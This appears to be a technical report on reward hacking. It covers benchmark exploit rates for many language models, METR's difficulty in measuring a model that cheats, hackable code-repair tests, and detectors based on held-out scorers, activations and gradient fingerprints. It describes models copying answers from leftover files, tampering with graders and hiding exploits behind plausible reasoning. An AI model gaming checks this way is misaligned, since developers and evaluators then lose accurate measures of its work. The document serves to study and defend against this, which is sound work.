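The benchmark has four families of tasks, each with six steps. The model builds a data pipeline, traces a fault through logs, speeds up a program or reconstructs a data set from fragments. It works in an isolated environment with a command line, Python and file access. Thaman ran the steps separately and in chains of up to seven tasks. The instructions did not mention monitoring.

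A program outside the environment judges success by recomputing the answers, and separate rules search the logs for exploits. A model that copies the right answer from a leftover file therefore counts as both successful and exploitative. The harder versions in the table have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities to exploit.

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
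|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
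| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate but very different exploit rates, so a high success rate did not require exploitation. Every model's exploit rate rose on the harder versions, where successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that exploits become more attractive when honest work takes longer.

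Exploits were also more common in longer chains and rose sharply at five steps, perhaps because the fifth step is the first whose result the model can't fully verify for itself. Some increase would occur anyway, because each chain counts as one observation and a longer chain has more steps where an exploit can occur. If every step carried a 2% risk, 9.6% of five-step chains would contain an exploit.

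The lowest rates are uncertain. Thaman's design gives about 275 observations per model, and finding no exploits in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. A manual audit of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but even if 6% of unflagged runs contained one, an audit of that size would find none about 5% of the time. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the table does not show the rates of current models.

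### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Thaman's most direct evidence on reinforcement learning is a comparison of two models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families.

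Because the two models started from the same pretraining, the difference must come largely from later training. It can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because R1-Zero also lacked V3's supervised training, which may have taught V3 to follow a task's intent. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened exploits, supervised training could have suppressed them, or both. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

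A cleaner experiment would continue training one supervised model both with and without reinforcement learning, and test checkpoints from each branch for exploitation. If exploitation became more common only in the branch with reinforcement learning, that would be much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning causes it. Repeating the experiment with training tasks that are easier or harder to exploit would then show whether the algorithm or the reward mattered more.

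Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where models more focused on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher rates. The grouping is debatable because it places Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the reasoning side and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other, although Sonnet 4.5 can also reason at length before answering. Since the pattern appears at all three companies, it is less likely to be an accident at one of them, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

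The size of the DeepSeek gap is more reliable than the small exploit rates reported for V3. Thaman gives V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for individual task families, but with roughly 70 observations per family, a single exploit would give 1.4%. The reported rates therefore do not appear to be calculated directly from counts in the stated sample.

### Hardening the environment

Thaman also tried to make the environment harder to exploit by moving unnecessary files out of reach, protecting the grader, randomising intermediate outputs and verifying individual steps. Together, these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

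Protecting the grader reduced the rate to 3.8%, the largest effect of any single change. Restricting file access reduced it to 4.1%, verifying steps to 4.4% and randomising outputs to 5.2%. If the four changes had acted independently, together they would have reduced the rate to about 1.3%. The measured rate with all four was 0.8%, which suggests that they covered different exploits and that no single change would have been enough.

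The baseline of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates in the table, so the hardening comparison may cover a different mix of tasks. The reduction is still large enough to show that access to the grader and its files matters. It doesn't show that the models had become less inclined to exploit a check, because they had fewer opportunities to do so and the rules could detect only known kinds of exploit.

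Removing the opportunity for an exploit is useful in training by itself, because an exploit that never succeeds earns no extra reward, so reinforcement learning gives the model no incentive to use it more often.

### A time horizon that depends on how cheating counts

Exploitation also makes capability harder to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. It counts an attempt to improve the score as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

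| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and the last is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

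A simplified example shows how the estimates can move so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths:

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 70%, 40% and 20%, and the 50% point is at about 10 hours. If it counts as success, the rates are 90%, 80% and 80%, so the 50% point is beyond the longest task. If the cheating attempts are discarded, the 50% point is at 64 hours, but that estimate depends on only four attempts at the longest tasks.

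Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task by permitted means, but it may understate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating is sound only if the remaining attempts are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly on hard tasks. In Sol's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

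Based on benchmark results from OpenAI and the longer trend in AI capabilities, METR believed that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. This makes the 270-hour figure implausible as a measure of ability, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model.

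### Gradual drift and discrete acts

Text and code require different evidence of reward hacking. In text, detecting a drift towards wordiness requires comparing many answers from different checkpoints, because a single answer with ten extra words may still be good. Suppose answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 150, and training raises the average by 30. With 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, that increase is more than four times its standard error.

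A person or an automatic monitor can identify an altered test or an invented result from a single log, but such acts may be rare. If a model exploits a check in 1% of runs, a developer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even a few such acts can invalidate a whole result, as they did for METR, because they may be concentrated in the tasks that most affect the estimate.

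The remedies also differ. A developer can often block an exploit outright by protecting a file or rejecting an invalid output. Developers cannot simply ban length and formatting, because users sometimes need a list or a longer explanation. Correcting the reward for these features requires estimating how much people value them in each kind of answer, and a blanket penalty can make answers worse.

Evaluators can measure some gradual changes by defining a specific event and comparing how often it occurs before and after training. For example, they can record whether a model endorses a false belief, or which type of opening a story uses.

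## Checking a training run with measures the reward cannot influence

The proxy reward rises both in successful runs and in runs where the policy exploits it, so a developer needs to tell them apart using other measurements that training cannot directly increase. Much of the preparation has to happen before training, because some ratings must be kept out of the reward model's training data for an independent check.

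### Before training: omissions and known bad outputs

The first step is to write down what people want from the outputs and mark which items the reward measures. For the live chord system, the list would have included variety over a whole session, which none of the coherence networks measured. Each item the reward leaves out needs its own measurement during the run, even a crude one such as the number of distinct chords.

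The next check is to draw many outputs from the starting model for a few dozen prompts, rank them by proxy reward, and read or listen to the top ones. This best-of-*n* sampling selects for many of the same errors that training would reinforce, but it needs no training run. The top outputs should be mixed with randomly chosen ones and the scores hidden, because a reviewer who knows that an output scored well is more likely to like it. If the reviewer doesn't prefer the top outputs, the reward needs work. If the reviewer does prefer them, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because training may move the policy much further from the starting model.

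The next step is to estimate how often the reward accepts outputs that are certainly bad. A simple way to make them is to damage good ones, for example by repeating one bar throughout, inserting ten seconds of silence, cutting off the ending or attaching the chords of a different song. The estimate is the share of damaged outputs that pass or, if the reward is graded, the share that score at least as high as the originals. If the reward accepts none of 100 damaged outputs, the true rate could still be about 3%.

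Even a reward that accepts few incorrect outputs can reinforce many of them when correct outputs are rare. Suppose a reward accepts every correct output and 5% of the incorrect ones. If 20% of the model's outputs are correct, one in six accepted outputs is incorrect. On harder prompts, where only 2% are correct, 71% of accepted outputs are incorrect, and training would mostly reinforce those.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

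Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, estimated such rates for software repair tasks, where a model writes a patch for a reported problem and earns the reward if the project's tests pass. Rajan had a language model write patches meant to pass without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch and the project's reference fix on the same inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

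By this measure, 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were hackable when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Both models saw part of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not see. When Sonnet 5.5 was not shown any of the fix, the rate was 32.0%. The hackability rate therefore depends on which model writes the patches and what it is shown, as well as on the tests.

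A patch that differs from the reference may also be a valid alternative. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the reference excerpt. The tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

Supposedly bad outputs need checking too. The audit's first version reported a rate of 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks it flagged, the only patches that passed were the correct fix.

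Rajan also examined patches in three public training sets. Each patch had passed its tests, so it would have earned the full reward.

| Training set | Patches checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

The differences between the sets may partly reflect the stricter review of Open-SWE-Traces. Language models made all the final judgements. On SWE-smith, two models agreed that 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one of them.

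Rajan tested the graders for 40 scientific tasks on reference outputs altered by scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting them short. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results, even though none of the attacks had succeeded on those five tasks.

Adding more tests does not always help. When a language model wrote tests to block the known exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix, so they would have penalised correct work. Another model judged whether the new tests blocked the exploits, and only 31 of its 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the code were right. A new check should therefore be run on both a good output and a bad one before it becomes part of the reward.

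### Control scorers on other seeds and other data

When the reward is a learned model, developers can train extra scorers in the same way but leave them out of the reward. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) did this for models that design molecules in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. The reward was a classifier's confidence that a molecule would be active against a particular protein. They split the known molecules in half and trained three classifiers of the same type.

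| Classifier | Training data | What a growing gap below the optimised score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised scorer | First half | – |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | The outputs exploit accidents of one trained classifier |
| Data control | Second half | The outputs exploit accidents of one classifier or of its data |

If the model control lags, averaging several seeds should help. If only the data control lags, the problem is in the training data, and the developer needs more or better ratings.

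The optimised score kept rising, while both control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the molecules exploited biases in the scorer or its data, and suggested stopping optimisation when the control scores stop improving.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, pointed out that a gap between optimised and control scores can exist before any optimisation. They tested the three classifiers on molecules that none had been trained on, and on close variants of them. For one protein, the molecules with the highest optimised scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. The data sets had only 667 to 842 molecules, at most 140 of them active, so classifiers with about the same overall accuracy ranked different molecules highest.

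From these held-out molecules, Langevin and colleagues calculated the expected control score at each level of the optimised score. During optimisation, control scores did not fall below the expected range. When they used data and classifiers that agreed better from the outset, and started the search from held-out molecules, the gap almost disappeared. They note that this does not rule out exploitation in the original experiment.

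It helps to measure the ordinary gap between proxy reward and control score before training. For example, outputs with a proxy reward of about 0.8 might average 0.65 on the control at that point. If outputs with the same proxy reward later average 0.64, there is no new sign of exploitation, but if they average 0.45, the policy has probably found outputs that the proxy overrates. Best-of-*n* samples from the starting model can extend this baseline to higher rewards.

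Control scorers like these cannot detect errors they share with the reward. All three classifiers used the same description of each molecule and labels from the same source. Langevin and colleagues found that some generated molecules were useless for drug discovery even where the control scores closely followed the optimised score.

### Making a held-out scorer more independent

A held-out scorer is more independent of the reward if it uses a different pretrained network, different raters or a different kind of measurement. If a speech model's reward is based on one recogniser's transcripts, adding a second recogniser is a modest improvement. It may reveal words that only the first recogniser transcribes correctly, but it will probably also give a monotone reading a perfect score. Measuring pitch variation covers this quality, which neither recogniser scores.

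The scorer must also be reliable on the outputs that training produces. One test is to score real examples as well. If a reward model scores synthetic speech above the professional recordings that the speech should resemble, as in the experiment with older listeners, it needs attention before anyone relies on it. Another test is to have people rate about 100 outputs from a late checkpoint and check whether the scorer still agrees with them.

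Using a held-out scorer to select checkpoints makes it slightly less independent. Suppose 50 checkpoints are equally good and the scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The checkpoint with the highest score will appear about 0.2 points better than it is. Selection puts much weaker optimization pressure on the score than training does, but a final evaluation should still use a measure not used in the selection, preferably human judgement.

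### Disagreement within a reward model ensemble

A wide spread in the scores from an ensemble of reward models, all trained for the same purpose, is a warning sign that needs no new ratings. The scores are close on familiar outputs, where the training data constrain all the models, but can diverge on unfamiliar ones because each model extrapolates differently. Suppose four reward models score one song at 0.71, 0.73, 0.70 and 0.72, and another at 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.55. The averages are almost the same, but the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.27, so the second song is a better candidate for a human check.

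If the average spread grows during training, the policy is probably moving into outputs that the ratings do not cover. A developer can also subtract the spread from the reward, but training then pushes the policy to reduce the spread, so it is no longer an independent check.

Low disagreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. The average of *k* models then has an error variance of

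$$0.8+\frac{0.2}{k}$$

which is 0.85 for four models and still just above 0.8 for a hundred. The spread reflects only the part of the error that differs between models, here a fifth of the total variance.

Reward models that share pretraining are likely to have correlated errors because they represent outputs in the same way. If the pretrained network represents a lively reading and a flat one almost identically, every reward model in an ensemble built on it will give the two similar scores. Training the models on ratings from the same people also correlates their errors.

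An ensemble also can't reward a quality that none of its members measure. Wu and colleagues trained each type of coherence network for their chord system with two random seeds, and variety still collapsed without the adversarial reward.

### Three scores for generated sound

An audio experiment shows how a scorer not used for selection can change the interpretation of a result. In *SCORE*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated sound clips from text descriptions and chose among them with best-of-*n* sampling. Audiobox Aesthetics scored production quality, while CLAP and AQAScore measured how well the sound matched the text. CLAP compares embeddings of the text and the audio. AQAScore is the probability that an audio language model answers "yes" when asked whether the clip contains what the text describes.

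| Selection | Production quality | CLAP | AQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.73 | 0.65 | 90.05% |
| Best production quality | 6.32 | 0.67 | 89.49% |
| Best CLAP | 5.81 | 0.72 | 91.57% |
| Best average of the two, after rescaling | 6.21 | 0.71 | 91.43% |

Selecting for production quality alone raised CLAP but lowered AQAScore below the level of ordinary sampling. A developer who checked only CLAP would have concluded that text match had improved slightly. Jung and colleagues treat the conflicting results as evidence of "verifier hacking", their term for over-reliance on a single score.

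The evidence that text match declined is weak. AQAScore fell by 0.56 percentage points, about one standard deviation between runs, and each method had only three runs. The increase in CLAP was also smaller than its variation between runs of ordinary sampling. Selecting for production quality therefore had no clear effect on text match. Confirming a decline would require more runs or human judgements of whether the clips matched their descriptions.

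Selecting on both rewards kept most of the gain in production quality and improved both measures of text match. This is stronger evidence that the reward should include the quality it omitted than that the original reward was exploited.

### Counting distinct outputs with the Vendi Score

Variety needs a measure for whole sets of outputs, such as the Vendi Score from the chord experiments. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define diversity as the exponential of the entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues. For *n* outputs, the matrix *K* contains the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. If λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>n</sub> are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

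$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

Dividing by *n* makes the eigenvalues add up to 1, so the formula treats them like probabilities. An eigenvalue of zero contributes nothing.

Take four melodies, A, A, B and B, where the two As are identical, the two Bs are identical, and A and B have nothing in common. Then

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

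Each pair contributes one eigenvalue of 1/2 and one of 0. The entropy is −2 × ½ ln ½ = ln 2, so the Vendi Score is 2, meaning the set of four melodies effectively contains two distinct ones.

The score depends on the network that computes the similarities. If its embeddings give A and B a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75. With a similarity of 0.9, the score drops to 1.22. Scores from different embeddings are therefore not comparable, even for the same melodies. The embedding also should not come from the reward model, although it did in the chord experiments.

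A single score also combines several properties. A set with three copies of melody A and one of melody B, where the two have no similarity, scores 1.75. A set with two copies of each and a similarity of 0.5 gets the same score, because its melodies are more evenly spread but more alike. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, divide diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly items are spread over them) and disparity (how much the categories differ). To compare 21 measures, they built test sets of 10,000 items from simulated data and Wikipedia texts, changing one component at a time. Differences in disparity were the hardest to detect. The most widely used measure, average pairwise distance, did worse than several others on all three components, and Graph Entropy did best overall.

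One weakness of averaging dissimilarity over pairs of outputs is that the average rises less with each doubling of the number of distinct groups. If the groups are equally large and have nothing in common, going from two groups to four and then to eight raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, while the Vendi Score doubles each time.

The Vendi Score also depends on sample size, because it cannot exceed the number of outputs. If a model can produce only 100 songs, all completely dissimilar and equally likely, 10 samples give a score of about 9.4, 100 samples about 57, and 1,000 samples about 95. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires the same number of outputs, the same prompts and the same sampling settings.

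Variety among outputs for the same prompt also needs to be measured separately from variety across prompts. A model that always writes the same song for a given prompt can still get a variety score of 100 on a set of 100 unrelated prompts. Drawing 20 outputs for each of several prompts and scoring each prompt separately would expose the repetition.

As with the chord progressions, the target is the diversity of real data, not the highest possible score, because a set of unrelated random noises can score as high as *n*. The real and generated sets should contain the same number of outputs, come from comparable prompts and be scored with the same embedding. Scoring several random subsets of the real data shows how much the target varies by chance. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the score with a measure of quality.

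### What to record during training

A developer should save the model at regular intervals and generate outputs from each checkpoint for the same few hundred prompts, none of them used in training. Reusing the prompts removes much of the noise from comparisons, because every checkpoint is tested on the same mix of easy and hard prompts. The table lists a basic set of measurements.

| Measurement | What it helps to detect |
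|---|---|
| Proxy reward, with each component separate | Failed optimisation, or one component rising at another's expense |
| KL divergence per output | Sudden jumps and overall drift from the reference model |
| Held-out scores | Gains in reward without gains in quality |
| Length, including the longest and shortest outputs | Padding, early stopping and endless outputs |
| Repetition within an output | Loops that a set-level measure may miss |
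| Share of invalid outputs | Broken formats and missing end tokens |
| Diversity within and across prompts | Collapse to a few outputs |

Distributions are often more useful than averages. If 2% of speech clips run to the maximum length of 60 seconds instead of the usual 10 seconds, the average rises by only one second, which could be mistaken for slightly slower speech. The share of clips at the maximum length makes the fault obvious.

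The developer should also choose a stopping rule in advance. A single lower held-out score may be noise, so a reasonable rule is to stop after two consecutive checkpoints each score below the best one by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Waiting for the second score does little harm, because the developer can return to an earlier saved checkpoint.

### A worked run

The numbers in this example are invented. A model generates short pieces of music, and its reward is a network's prediction of how much people will enjoy each piece. The held-out score runs from 0 to 10 and comes from a second network with different pretraining, trained on ratings from different people. Each checkpoint generates one piece for each of the same 200 prompts, and the difference between two held-out scores has a standard error of 0.1. A comparable set of 200 real pieces has a diversity of 28, and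 13% of its bars are repeats.

| Updates | Proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Held-out score | Diversity | Repeated bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 5.0 | 30 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.55 | 4 | 5.6 | 30 | 12% |
| 400 | 0.66 | 9 | 6.0 | 28 | 14% |
| 600 | 0.74 | 16 | 5.9 | 20 | 25% |
| 800 | 0.80 | 26 | 5.4 | 12 | 41% |

Length stays about the same throughout, and 1% of outputs are invalid at every checkpoint.

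The best choice is the checkpoint after 400 updates. Its held-out score differs by only one standard error from the score after 600 updates, so it is not reliably better. But between those two checkpoints, diversity falls from the level of real music to well below it, and repetition nearly doubles. By 800 updates, the held-out score has dropped six standard errors from its peak while the proxy reward has kept rising, as in the experiments with gold reward models. If the model's quality matters enough, the developer could also test checkpoints between 400 and 600 updates.

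Other readings after 800 updates would point to a different problem:

| Explanation | Proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Held-out score | Diversity | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable training | 0.35 | 90 | 3.1 | 35 | 30% of outputs are invalid |
| Faulty held-out scorer | 0.80 | 26 | 5.4 | 27 | Listeners prefer this checkpoint to the one after 400 updates |
| Harmless concentration | 0.80 | 26 | 6.5 | 28 | Diversity began at 45, and the lost outputs were mostly poor |

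When training is unstable, the reward falls, so the policy is not successfully exploiting the reward. The developer should restart the run from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

If listeners disagree with the held-out scorer, the next step is to find out what is lowering its scores. For example, the newer pieces may be quieter, and the scorer may have learned to associate low volume with amateur recordings. Turning down the volume of real recordings and scoring them again would test this. The developer also needs enough listener judgements, or they may discard a reliable scorer because of a few chance preferences.

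A fall in diversity can be harmless if the starting model produced many failures, since there are more ways to write a bad piece than a good one. To test for this, evaluators can compare diversity across checkpoints using equal numbers of pieces that score above a fixed threshold on a held-out measure. If diversity among these pieces is unchanged, training has mainly removed poor pieces, but if it has also dropped, users have lost good alternatives.

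### Blind comparisons after training

The final test should compare checkpoints with each other as well as with the base model, because an over-optimised model can still be better than the one it started from. Suppose listeners prefer the checkpoint after 400 updates to the base model in 73% of comparisons, and the one after 800 updates in 62%. Under the usual model of pairwise preferences, the later checkpoint would win only 38% of comparisons with the earlier one.

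Listeners should not know which model made which clip, and the order should vary at random. The clips should be generated from the same prompts, played at the same loudness, and long enough for the likely faults to become noticeable. In their study with musicians, Wu and colleagues also kept the tempo, tasks and sampling temperature the same for every model.

The number of judgements depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If the true win rate is *p*, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% with roughly

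$$N=\left(\frac{0.98+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent judgements.

| True win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

Halving the win rate's margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so a test with 30 comparisons can detect only large differences. These figures exclude ties. If listeners call a fifth of the comparisons ties, detecting a 60% win rate among the rest takes about 240 comparisons in total.

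Judgements from the same person are not fully independent either. If each listener makes *m* judgements with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per listener and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 190 judgements become about 370, which requires 19 listeners. Judgements of the same pair are also correlated, so it is important to use many different prompts; 370 judgements of the same five pairs would reveal little about other prompts.

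Rating scales have similar limits. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.5 between two separate groups takes about 63 ratings per model, and detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390. Having each person rate both models usually helps because it removes differences in how generously people rate. But a study with 12 people, the number in the chord experiment, has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between the models only if it is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings.

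Five checkpoints allow ten pairwise comparisons, and testing them all makes a false positive more likely. In the worked run, it would be enough to compare the checkpoint after 400 updates with the base model and with its two neighbouring checkpoints. Dividing the 5% error rate among these three comparisons raises the number of judgements each one needs to detect a 60% win rate from 190 to about 260.

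Comparing single clips can miss a loss of variety. Listeners might prefer a piece from the checkpoint after 600 updates but grow tired of that model after hearing several. To test variety, it is better to play listeners four pieces from each checkpoint for the same prompt and ask which set they would rather have. They must hear several pieces for each judgement, so this takes more listening time to reach the same statistical precision.

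## Detectors that read activations, gradients or transcripts

Held-out scores and output statistics can show that a run has gone wrong, but they often don't identify which outputs are responsible. A detector gives each output a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. Some detectors read only the text. Others use a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) or the gradient (the change in weights that an output would cause in training).

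### AUROC and false alarms

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the share of hacks (outputs that exploit the reward) the detector flags against the share of clean outputs it flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean output, with ties counting as half. Suppose two hacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean outputs score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The hack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

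A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when hacks are rare, because AUROC does not depend on how common hacks are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are hacks, and a detector flags 95% of hacks and 5% of clean outputs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. If half of the outputs were hacks, 95% of its alarms would be correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases, and it is 0.99 if the scores of hacks and clean outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread.

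Whether 16% precision is good enough depends on how the flagged outputs are used. A reviewer who reads all 590 finds almost all the hacks while reading only 6% of the outputs. Automatically deleting the flagged outputs from the training data is riskier, especially if the false alarms are mostly good but unusual outputs, because removing them would make the data less varied.

### Outliers in the reward model's activations

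A reward model turns an output into a vector of activations and computes the score from that vector. *InfoRM* (2024) adds an information bottleneck, which trains the reward model to keep the information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. This makes the vectors more compact, and those of over-optimised outputs tend to lie far from the others.

To measure how far, a developer passes outputs from the starting model through the reward model and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of their vectors. An output from the trained policy with vector *z* then has the Mahalanobis distance

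$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

which measures distance relative to the starting model's normal variation. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An output 4 units from the mean on the first feature has a distance of 4, while one 4 units away on the second has a distance of 0.8. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that hacked responses were consistently outliers by this measure, while normal responses stayed close to those of the starting model.

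The calculation needs no labelled hacks. A developer could set the threshold at the distance that only 1% of the starting model's other outputs exceed. But a large distance means only that an output is unusual, so harmless changes from training, such as a new answer format, can also exceed the threshold.

The cluster separation index in *InfoRM* applies the same idea to a whole set of outputs. It groups the trained policy's vectors into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest output of the starting model, and sums the distances, weighted by cluster size. A sharp rise means that a large group of outputs has moved away from all the outputs sampled from the starting model.

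The index may not work with an ordinary reward model, whose vectors are more spread out and whose outliers were not always over-optimised outputs in the paper's comparison. A developer may therefore have to train a new reward model to use this detector.

Miao and colleagues introduced a related measure, energy loss, in 2025. It is the sum of the absolute values of the activations entering the policy's final layer, minus the same sum for those leaving it. An unusually large increase during training is the warning sign, so the measure requires a baseline from the starting model but no labelled hacks.

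In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) say that methods such as energy loss may be less effective on reasoning tasks, where a policy can exploit the reward and still write a plausible argument.

### Gradient fingerprints

They designed their own detector for hidden exploits like this. In their mathematics experiment, each prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, so the policy could use it and write a convincing derivation around it.

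The detector takes a prompt, the policy's response and the policy itself, and works as follows:

1. It selects the five layers that change the activations most and adds small trainable matrices to them.
2. It calculates how these matrices would have to change to make the response more probable.
3. It compresses the result to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection and scales it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
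4. It divides the fingerprints of many responses into two clusters.
5. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest each cluster's centre and decides which cluster contains more hacks.

In the experiments, GPT-5.3 took the place of the expert. If *d<sub>h</sub>* and *d<sub>c</sub>* are a fingerprint's squared distances from the centres of the hacking and clean clusters, the suspicion score is

$$\frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_c}}$$

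With distances of 0.4 and 1.0, the score is 0.65. A score above 0.5 means that the hacking centre is closer.

Wang and colleagues identified the true hacks in mathematics and code by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. A response counted as a hack if it was correct with the right hint but failed with the wrong one. The logic task used multiple-choice questions, where a policy could earn the reward by guessing. For this task, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

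The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of hacks that the detector flags. The truncation test cuts the policy's reasoning short at several points and checks whether the policy can already give the rewarded answer.

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | Truncation test | Language model reading the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |
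| Code | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
| Mathematics, first 10 steps | 76–77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |

These scores are hard to interpret alone because F1 depends on how common hacks are. By step 30, 78% of the responses to the logic questions were hacks, so a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 88% for hacks. Differences between detectors tested on the same responses are more informative than the absolute values.

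The method also needs enough of both hacked and non-hacked responses. On the mathematics task, F1 fell to 16% at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the clustering, which favours groups of similar size. The same problem would probably occur when only 1% of responses are hacks, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

The labels from the expert, GPT-5.3, were only roughly right. On code, it classed 94% to 100% of its examples from the cleaner cluster as honest, but 55% to 59% of that cluster was honest according to the wrong-hint test. GPT-5.3 still correctly identified the other cluster as the worse one, since about 90% of it was hacks.

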